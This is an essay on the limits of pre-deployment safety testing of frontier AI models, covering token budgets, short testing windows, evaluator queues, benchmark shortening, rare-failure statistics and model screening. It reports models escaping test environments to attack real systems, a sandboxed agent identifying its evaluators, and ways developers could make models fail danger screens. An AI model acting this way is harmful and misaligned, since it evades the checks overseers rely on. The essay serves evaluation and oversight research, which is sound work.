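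AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that models' scores on its hacking tasks kept climbing as AISI raised the token cap step by step. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering benchmarks, going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance by about 25%. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

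The low caps also distort time horizons. AISI put the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks at about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the lower cap made progress look slower. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

AISI explains this by comparing the tokens a model needs with the time a person needs. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may record a failure when the model ran out of tokens. AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software engineering, where models can test their own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped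 improving within its usual token budget.

For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher budget is usually the right one, at least when the likely attackers can afford it, but it is expensive. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, running a set of 78 hacking tasks with eight attempts at each would cost at most $7,800 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. With 50 million tokens per attempt, it would cost up to $156,000, although attempts that succeed early would reduce this.

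Evaluations get more expensive as models improve. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task rises with the time it takes a human, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. It had earlier estimated, using small budgets, that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, or grows almost sixfold in a year. At that rate, tests at the limit of a model's ability would need between 3.5 and six times as many tokens each year. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling about as quickly, but evaluators have to run the newest models, which are the most expensive.

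Evaluators could run only the large budget and record the model's progress along the way. METR warned in July 2026 that this may give different results from separate runs, since an agent that expects a week of work may choose a different strategy from one that expects a day. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs and to find the smallest budget that still gives a useful answer. Until such methods work, an evaluator with a limited budget must choose between testing more models and giving each one enough compute to show what it can do.

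### Days instead of weeks

More computing power doesn't help an evaluator who has too little access to the model, because even automated tests can end up waiting for the developer's servers. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study models before release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and request limits stop them from running large tests in the time they have.

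*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing durations that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so entries may contain errors. The table gives a selection.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
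| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and about a week in early 2025. Many developers never published how long their evaluators had, so any trend is hard to establish. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the most serious risks, and nearly all the periods in the table are shorter. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which roughly meets that standard.

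Short testing windows can also lead an evaluator to give no assessment. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. This leaves a gap in the public evidence, but that may be better than a reassuring report based on too little work.

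Developers have reasons to keep the testing window short. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation occupies more of the company's staff and can interfere with its release schedule. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of the model, but it would then have to show that the two versions are similar enough. Evaluators have little power to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He largely blames this dependence on companies' goodwill for the short windows and restricted access.

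One government can also delay another's testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The request became public just after the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

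The dispute was brief, but the order of testing affects capacity. Two institutes that test at the same time can each use the whole period before release. If one has to finish before the other starts, the second gets only the time that remains. In this case the larger British institute would have waited for the smaller US centre. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader.

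### How many models the institutes have tested

Published totals are small. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in December 2025 that the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, or about 15 a year. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. METR's *Evaluation reports* and an earlier METR list together show 13 reports from March 2023 to November 2025. A few cover two models, and METR wrote three of the 13 without the developer's involvement.

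These totals aren't directly comparable, because an evaluation might be a quick check of hacking ability or several weeks of work across many risks. Adding them together would also count some models twice, since the institutes often test the same ones. The totals don't show the institutes' maximum capacity either, because developers choose when to offer a model. But they do suggest the scale of current testing. The earlier invented example assumed 12 full evaluations a month, almost ten times AISI's average pace. Developers' own teams add a great deal of testing, but each works mainly on its own company's models, and a new company with a small budget would have to build such a team from nothing.

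### Queues and deadlines

An evaluator can fall badly behind even when it has enough capacity on average. Models arrive at irregular times and some take longer to test than others, so several can pile up while the evaluator is busy, and it can't recover the days it spent idle earlier.

The standard model of a queue shows how large the effect is. Suppose one evaluator takes models in order of arrival, the arrivals are random, and the time needed for each model varies randomly around an average, the *service time*. *Utilisation*, written ρ, is the share of the time that the evaluator is busy. Let *W* be the average time from a model's arrival to the end of its evaluation, measured in service times. By a general result called Little's law, the average number of models waiting or under test is ρ × *W*. A new arrival has to wait for all of those, at one service time each on average, and then needs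 one more for its own evaluation. So

*W* = ρ*W* + 1, which gives *W* = 1 / (1 − ρ).

If an evaluation lasts four weeks and the evaluator is busy 80% of the time, waiting and testing take an average of 20 weeks per model, five times the length of the evaluation. If the evaluator is busy 95% of the time, they take 80 weeks, or 20 times the length of the evaluation. The evaluator has enough capacity to test every model in both cases.

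Several teams that share one queue do much better, because a new model goes to whichever team is free first. The table compares one evaluator with five such teams under the same assumptions, with evaluations averaging four weeks.

| Utilisation | One evaluator | Five teams sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 80% | 20 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| 90% | 40 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 80 weeks | 18 weeks |

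The assumptions are rough. If every evaluation took exactly four weeks, models would wait half as long for a single evaluator. But competing developers often release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026, and this makes waits longer than they would be if releases came at random. Either way, delays rise steeply as spare capacity runs out. An institute that wants to respond quickly therefore has to keep some of its specialists free for part of the year, which can look wasteful to its funders.

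Sharing a queue doesn't help once models arrive faster than the teams can test them. Five teams that each need four weeks per evaluation can complete five every four weeks, or 65 a year. If six models arrive every four weeks, the backlog grows by one each time and reaches 13 after a year. The next model to arrive would then wait more than ten weeks for a team. After two years, the wait would be more than twenty weeks, by which time open-weight developers would probably have matched many of the models in the queue.

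Developers rarely wait for an evaluation to finish. They set a release date, and an evaluation that finishes afterwards can't affect the decision to release. A fixed deadline keeps the queue from growing, but the teams can't do any more work in total, so each model gets less. Suppose 20 models arrive every four weeks and each needs a report within that time. The five teams have 20 team-weeks between them, which leaves one team-week for each model instead of four.

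The loss of useful testing can be even greater, because some work takes the same time however short the evaluation is. If setting up access and writing the report take half a week, a four-week evaluation leaves three and a half weeks for testing, while a one-week evaluation leaves half a week, a seventh as much. Going by AISI's 2024 durations, a week is enough for a light round of automated tests, perhaps without the full quality checks. Testers would have little time for elicitation and probably none for an uplift study.

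Shallow testing is harder to notice than a backlog, where anyone can count the waiting models. Every model still has a report, and the reports may look more reassuring than they should. Testers who try less hard find fewer dangerous abilities, just as a small token budget makes a model look weaker at hacking. Shallow testing is therefore more likely to miss a danger than to exaggerate one, although Charnock and colleagues point out that hurried testing can also cause false alarms.

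Teams can reduce this problem by spending more time on some models than others. If a half-week screening test showed that 16 of the 20 models were clearly harmless, the other four could have three weeks each. This works only if the screening test is accurate and most of the models are far below the threshold. Cheaper training would make the second condition less likely to hold.

### Testing dangerous models safely

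To find out how dangerous a model is, evaluators often remove its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to do harmful things in a simulated setting. They need a secure environment that keeps the model away from real systems, and building one takes security engineers as well as hardware.

The danger became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that they did so autonomously. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that attempted an attack on a software supply chain. Even a model that stays inside its test environment may learn a lot about it. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test system. Despite the precautions,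 the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed some of its recent research.

Each test of a dangerous model therefore carries a risk, and the total risk grows with the number of tests. If every evaluation had an independent 1% chance of a serious incident, five teams doing 65 evaluations a year between them would have a 48% chance of at least one incident that year. The 1% is invented, and better security should reduce it. But some measures that make a test more accurate, such as larger token budgets and more repeated runs, also make it more dangerous because they give the model more opportunities to escape the test environment.

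Giving evaluators access to a model creates another weakness, because someone could steal the model or information about it through them. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, which found that access varies enormously between countries and companies, with no common framework for granting it. Precautions use up staff time. AISI divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need, and uses code names for companies and each testing exercise. Such rules probably make it harder to move a specialist to a different model at short notice. The agreements between the US centre and developers also allow for testing in classified facilities, which restricts that work to people with security clearance.

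The need for secure testing limits how quickly evaluation can expand. A new organisation can rent computers within days, but it can't safely test a model that might attack other systems until it has a secure environment and people who know how to watch the model. In October 2026, three years after its founding, AISI described how it had strengthened its own environment and said that work remained. Skipping the tests would not be safer, because users will run a released model far more often than any evaluator does, and with less supervision.

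Some evaluators want outside testing to start earlier, while a model is still being trained. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Starting earlier would also give evaluators more time before release. But a developer produces many intermediate versions of a model, and testing even three of them would triple the work unless most of the evaluations were brief. Chan supports earlier testing and better isolation but doubts that they solve the underlying problem that people struggle to contain a system far more intelligent than they are.

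## Sampling: which questions to ask and which models to test

An evaluator with too many models to test fully can ask each one fewer questions or test only some of them. Both methods save a lot of money and work well for comparing models and estimating how many have a problem. They work much less well for showing that a particular model is safe, which is usually what matters before a release.

### Shorter tests with item response theory

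Long tests contain many redundant questions. If almost every model that gets one question right also gets another right, an evaluator learns little by asking both. *Item response theory*, which the designers of exams such as the SAT use, helps to find such questions. It starts from a table of past answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied it to language models. In their version, the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly is

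*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵢ*θ* + *β*ᵢ)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, and a higher *β*ᵢ means a harder question. The *discrimination*, *α*ᵢ, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If *α* is 1, a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance on a question with *β* = 0 and a 27% chance on one with *β* = 3. The full version gives each model several abilities, and each question a separate discrimination for each ability, because a question about law needs different skills from one about algebra.

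A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. For a given discrimination, the information in an answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%, so a question at 95% gives about a fifth as much information as one at 50%. High discrimination helps most when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability, according to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025).

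Maia Polo and colleagues used the theory to shorten MMLU, a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They collected answers from 395 models and used three-quarters of the models to estimate *α* and *β* for every question. Then they grouped questions with similar values and kept one from each group, 100 in all. A new model's ability is estimated from its answers to those 100 questions, and the formula then predicts its chance of answering each of the others correctly. The final score combines these predictions with the 100 real answers, each weighted by the size of its group. For recent models whose answers weren't used to choose the questions, the estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The same approach cut the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests that includes MMLU, from 29,000 questions to 180.

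*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) selects questions without measuring models' ability. It finds pairs of questions on which confidence in the right answer is correlated across models, then picks the few questions that best represent the others. Samples of 1 to 30 questions chosen this way ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than random samples of the same size. In one example, predictions based on a model's answers to 30 questions matched 92% of its answers to 842 others.

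Another way to reduce computation is to ask weak models fewer questions. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of tests, can cost more than $10,000 to run on one model. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, designed Flash-HELM, which first estimates a model's rank from a sample of 20 questions. If the model is clearly near the bottom, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the whole set, so only a candidate for first place gets the full test. On seven new models, Flash-HELM gave nearly the same ranks as the full test with up to 200 times less computation.

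Perlitz and colleagues also found that HELM's rankings hardly changed when they dropped individual questions but became unreliable when they dropped whole subjects. An evaluator who is short of time should probably ask fewer questions about each danger rather than skip one, such as biology, altogether.

### Why agent tests are harder to shorten

Researchers have not been able to cut agent tests as much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tried several ways of shortening eight of them. The most reliable was to keep only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. Even for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method for each test still ranked about 90% of pairs correctly.

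One reason is that agent tests have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds, while a *static* test, in which the model simply answers questions, may contain thousands. Agents' results also vary between runs, and a task that separates strong agents from weak ones under one scaffold may not do so under another. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another, with the average correlation between two tasks ranging from 0.03 to 0.30 across the eight tests. Hugging Face adds that there is almost nothing to cut in tests where every attempt involves training a new model, because the training is the main cost.

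Newer methods have gone further on coding tasks. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimated agents' scores on four sets of software tasks from a tenth of the tasks in each. Its method chooses each task based on the results so far, then predicts the outcomes of the tasks it skips. The average error was between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on the set, and the largest error was between about 2.6 and 6 points. However, all four sets belong to the SWE-bench family, and the tested agents could share a base model or a scaffold with the agents used to build the method. An agent with a new design might be harder to predict.

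Evaluators can also shorten each task. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping an agent once further steps are unlikely to change the result. This makes sense for routine comparisons, but much less sense for tests of dangerous abilities. AISI found that some hacking tasks needed at least ten million tokens, so an agent that seems stuck may still succeed.

### Rankings and danger thresholds

Most of these methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models, which doesn't show whether a model is below a danger threshold. If all new models improve by the same amount, their ranking stays the same even if they all cross the threshold.

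Shortening a test distorts agents' scores more than their rankings. Ndzomga found that short tests explained 90% of the variation in agents' full scores under the easiest conditions but only 54% under harder ones, while the rankings stayed about as accurate. Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case on SWE-bench Pro, where a tenth of the tasks, chosen for their middling difficulty, put agents in almost exactly the right order but gave raw scores that were off by 23 percentage points on average. Such a selection leaves out the tasks that nearly every agent solves or nearly every agent fails, so its raw score can be far from the score on the whole test. Ndzomga warns against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

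Even a good estimate can be too rough near a threshold. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 50%, and a short test puts it at 48%. An error of 2 points, the average for tinyBenchmarks on MMLU, would be enough to hide that the model had reached the threshold.

The choice of tasks may be a bigger problem. Ndzomga's filter drops the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, because they add little to a ranking. But the first model with a new dangerous ability would stand out on those tasks, and an evaluator who no longer ran them would miss it. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full test after a sudden rise in success on the remaining tasks. This would probably catch a general improvement but could miss a model that had become much better at one kind of attack.

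Shortened tests also rely on new models resembling old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers hard ones, and they recommend updating the chosen questions regularly. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a finding that a random sample of questions still competes well with more sophisticated methods, particularly for unfamiliar systems. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) did better than random samples by improving both the choice of questions and the prediction, but their approach performed poorly when they had results from very few earlier models. An evaluator looking for a new danger may well have to test an unfamiliar system with few earlier examples to learn from.

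Many variants can distort the ranking. HELM scored models by how often they beat the others, and Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two swapped places depending on whether a weaker model was included. They point out that a developer could push its model to the top by submitting many slightly worse copies.

Rankings can still help to judge whether a model is below a threshold. If a full evaluation has shown that a reference model is well below the threshold, a model that ranks far below it in the dangerous ability is probably below the threshold too. A ranking of general knowledge isn't enough, because a small model fine-tuned on virology could rank low and still be the most dangerous one on the list.

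Even on a full test, a low score is evidence of safety only under further assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that, in addition to good elicitation, evaluators must have thought of every way the model could cause harm and chosen test tasks that any model capable of the real harm could do. A short test adds the assumption that the missing questions would not have changed the result. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, with outside experts checking them. This seems especially worthwhile for short tests, because a reader who sees only the score can't tell how much of it is prediction.

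### Failures too rare to see

Some dangers depend less on what a model can do than on how often it misbehaves. A safeguard might hold thousands of times and then fail. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

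*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would then need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

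The cost depends on the kind of trial. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimated that running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about one cent for a typical short question and $1.19 for a software repair task from SWE-bench Verified. At those prices, 30,000 trials would cost about $300 with short questions and $36,000 with repair tasks. For 1,000 models, the totals would be $300,000 and $36 million.

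A model that passes such a test could still fail many times. If it failed once in 10,000 requests and received a billion requests a day, it would fail 100,000 times a day. The bound also covers only the kinds of request in the test. An evaluator who tries 300 different prompts 100 times each runs 30,000 trials but learns about only 300 prompts, and could easily miss a rare prompt that always makes the model fail.

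### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from each request than whether the model misbehaved. They measured the request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. Two requests might both get a harmless answer at the first attempt, even if one has a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a million. Most of the risk in wide use often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these would be in a much larger set of requests.

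The method first converts each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. It uses only the ten highest scores in the sample. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, the share of requests that exceed a very high score often follows a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share above *ψ*, then

log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

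The evaluator fits this straight line to the ten scores and extends it. The highest score expected among *n* requests is roughly the score that a fraction 1/*n* of requests exceed, so *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, where *a* is negative. Converting that score back gives the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 900 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample, were too low nearly three-quarters of the time.

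The forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the evaluator. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who change their approach after a failed attempt break this assumption. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to chance, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. The larger sets in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the samples, while a popular model may receive billions of requests.

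The measurements themselves can also take a lot of work. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the model's own probabilities for one specific harmful answer, which was quick but required more than black-box access. An evaluator without that access has to repeat each request many times, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per request. To reduce this work, they suggest stopping early on requests that are unlikely to be among the worst.

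A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten could help evaluators decide which models should get 30,000 trials, but it is too rough to show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Random audits

The same arithmetic applies to choosing models. If a proportion *p* of all models is dangerous and an evaluator fully tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one dangerous model is

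1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of models are dangerous, testing 299 models chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous model, whether there are 10,000 models or a million. But random audits of this size leave most dangerous models unfound, because 299 tests find only about three on average. With 10,000 models, about 97 of the 100 dangerous ones would remain unfound. With a million, about 9,997 of 10,000 would.

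The calculation assumes that a full test never misses a dangerous model. If it catches only 80% of them, the evaluator needs 373 tests for the same 95% chance.

A random audit is much better at measuring how common a problem is. If all 299 models in the sample pass a reliable test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of models are dangerous, by the same reasoning as for rare failures. A regulator could use that figure to decide whether wider testing is worth the money. But the evaluator needs a reasonably complete list of models to draw from. Public repositories provide one for open-weight models, but companies don't list the models they use privately.

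### Weighting by use, risk or ancestry

An evaluator who wants to prevent harm can do better than choosing models purely at random, for example by making a model's chance of selection proportional to its use. If 100 of 10,000 models accounted for 90% of all use, testing those 100 would cover most of the people who might receive bad medical advice or faulty code. Downloads from public repositories are concentrated on a small share of the models. But weighting by use does little against deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model and may well prefer an obscure one.

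For misuse, weighting the sample by signs of risk makes more sense. These signs include a capable base model, training data about pathogens, or a description that advertises the removal of safeguards. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 models show such signs, and 80 of the 100 dangerous models are among them. If the evaluator spends 250 of the 299 tests on this group and 49 on the rest, the tests find about 20 dangerous models on average, compared with three in a simple random sample. If the signs were unrelated to danger, the evaluator would still find about three, so using them has little downside.

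Weighting makes it harder to estimate the total, because each result has to count in inverse proportion to the model's chance of selection. In this example, each test in the high-risk group stands for four models and each test outside it stands for about 184. Finding one dangerous model among the 49 tested outside the group would add about 184 to the estimated total, when the true number outside the group is only 20. Still, an evaluator should keep some tests for models that look harmless, since the signs of risk may be wrong.

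Evaluators can also group models by ancestry. Derivatives of the same base model tend to resemble each other, so testing a tenth model from one family usually reveals less than testing the first from another. Survey statisticians measure this loss with a *design effect* of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of models tested in each family and *r* is the correlation between models in the same family. With ten models from each family and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 299 tests give about as much information about the whole population as 54 independent ones. An evaluator who wants to know how common a problem is should therefore test a few models from each of many families.

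To find as many dangerous models as possible, the evaluator should test the close relatives of any model that turns out to be dangerous, since related models resemble each other. This works well when the danger comes from the base model, but less well when a developer added it by fine-tuning a single copy.

Ancestry also affects the choice of questions. Vivek and colleagues found that patterns from BERT models, an older family of language models, carried over poorly to other families. The most reliable patterns came from a mixture of families, so an evaluator who expects many new designs should use as varied a set of models as possible to choose questions.

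### Screening every model first

Suppose 1,000 models need testing and ten of them are dangerous. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's prices, running the automated agent tests with eight repeats costs about $35,600 a model, or $35.6 million for all of them. Screening every model at $100 each costs $100,000, and running the full tests on the 50 that look most dangerous costs another $1.78 million. The total is about $1.9 million, roughly a nineteenth of the cost of fully testing every model.

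If the screen catches 80% of dangerous models, eight of the ten are among the 50 and the other two are missed. Finding those two by testing everything would cost an extra $33.7 million, or nearly $17 million each. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one dangerous model could do. $17 million would be a low price for catching a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it is clearly too much for catching one that writes slightly better spam.

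The 80% figure is invented, and so is the implied false-alarm rate. For only 50 models to need a full test, the screen can wrongly flag at most 42 of the 990 harmless ones, or 4.2%. The table shows results for other screens, assuming full tests make no mistakes.

| Screen | Full tests | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, full tests for all | 1,000 | $35.6 million | 0 |
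| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 4.2% | 50 | $1.9 million | 2 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 107 | $3.9 million | 2 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 20% | 208 | $7.5 million | 0.5 on average |

The last screen seems the best choice for a serious danger. It flags models more readily and costs four times as much as the first screen, but it misses a quarter as many dangerous models and still saves nearly 80% of the cost of testing everything. Evaluators usually can't measure a screen's catch rate well because they know of so few dangerous models. If a screen caught eight of ten known examples, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

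Cheaper training would weaken any screen by making more models dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the first screen would flag 80 of them and 38 harmless ones. The cost would rise to about $4.3 million, and 20 dangerous models would pass undetected.

Screening a model's general ability for $100 or less is realistic. Song and colleagues used 100 ordinary questions, on subjects such as reasoning and coding, to predict scores on four agent tests. Across 14 models, the predictions had an average error of under 4 percentage points and ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly. This cost less than 1% as much as running the agent tests. A developer's existing results can also help. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a tool that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from known ones. It also describes a way to estimate how reliable each prediction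 is.

Nobody has shown that such predictions work equally well for dangerous abilities. They are probably good at identifying models that are too weak to be dangerous, which is the main purpose of a screen. Evaluators could adapt Flash-HELM's approach by asking more questions whenever the result is unclear. But Flash-HELM tests the best models most thoroughly, and a safety screen should instead focus on models close to the threshold, since a model far above it needs a full evaluation anyway.

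### Training to pass the screen

These calculations assume that developers don't try to beat the screen. If a full evaluation means weeks of delay, some will try. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how easily a model can get a misleadingly high score. The researchers deliberately trained three versions of BART, an older and much smaller language model, on HELM's public test questions. Two of them scored over 88% on a set of medical exam questions, while GPT-4o, the best model on the leaderboard, scored 86%.

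A developer facing a danger screen would want a low score, which is probably easier to arrange. The developer could train the model to refuse the screen's questions or answer them wrongly. An evaluator with white-box access could briefly retrain the model to see whether the ability comes back, but that would be hard to do for $100.

Secret questions help, but they conflict with the methods that make tests short. A test of 100 carefully chosen questions depends on giving every model the same 100, so one leak can spoil it. Drawing 100 new questions at random for each model is safer, but the score then has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, whereas tinyBenchmarks had an average error of about 2. The evaluator could reduce the error by asking several hundred questions, which is affordable if each costs a cent. Writing enough secret questions about weapons or hacking would take much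 more expert time.

A developer could also submit many versions of the same model. If a screen misses a dangerous model 20% of the time by chance, and the developer submits ten near-identical variants, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The evaluator can prevent this by treating close relatives as one model and fully testing the whole group if any member looks dangerous. But the evaluator then has to know which models are related, and a developer who is trying to cheat will not disclose that.

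Another defence is to fully test a random sample of the models that pass the screen. In the example with ten dangerous models, 950 models pass and two of them are dangerous. Fully testing 50 of the 950 would nearly double the total cost, with only a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. If cheating were so common that 5% of the models that passed were dangerous, the same 50 tests would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Such audits are therefore better suited to discovering that developers have learned to cheat the screen than to finding the last few dangerous models.

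The threat of an audit may also discourage cheating. With a 50 in 950 chance of selection, cheating stops being profitable on average once the penalty is more than 19 times what the developer would gain. Such a penalty might deter a large company with a reputation and a lot of revenue to lose. Someone who uploads models anonymously has little to lose, and a regulator may not be able to find them.

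## When a parent model's test results hold for its variants

Grouping models by ancestry saves the most work when an evaluator can test a base model once and apply the results to its derivatives. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the test measured. Capability results, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network, are more likely to hold because modifying a model usually leaves most of its abilities in place. Behaviour and safeguard results, such as how often a model lies or refuses to help with a weapon, may not hold because modification can greatly change these tendencies, even when nobody intends it to.

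Most of a model's abilities come from its long pre-training, and a short round of fine-tuning adds little to them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning mainly adjusted existing abilities and left the weights very close to the originals. Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that refusals are more fragile because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. If a slight change in the weights makes a model start with "Sure" instead of "I can't", a harmful answer often follows.

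### Fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two innocuous, general-purpose sets of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how consistent the effect is. They fine-tuned small models from Meta and Mistral on the same two datasets, leaving out any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five *random seeds*, numbers that set the chance elements of training, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including some control runs, they tested 150 copies on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but by varying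 amounts. After four passes through Dolly, a Llama copy might fulfil 73% of the requests or 82%, depending on the seed. Part of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Still, a safeguard result for one copy doesn't hold exactly even for another copy made the same way.

In the control runs, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and the harm scores were much lower. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from new content rather than from the training process.

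Han and Takahashi (2026) audited modified copies of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B that other people posted publicly (*Safety Direction Adapter*). The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from the developer's own instruction-following model. A negative number always means a worse result.

| Modified copy | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with hacking | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
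|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| CyberXP_Agent (Llama) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

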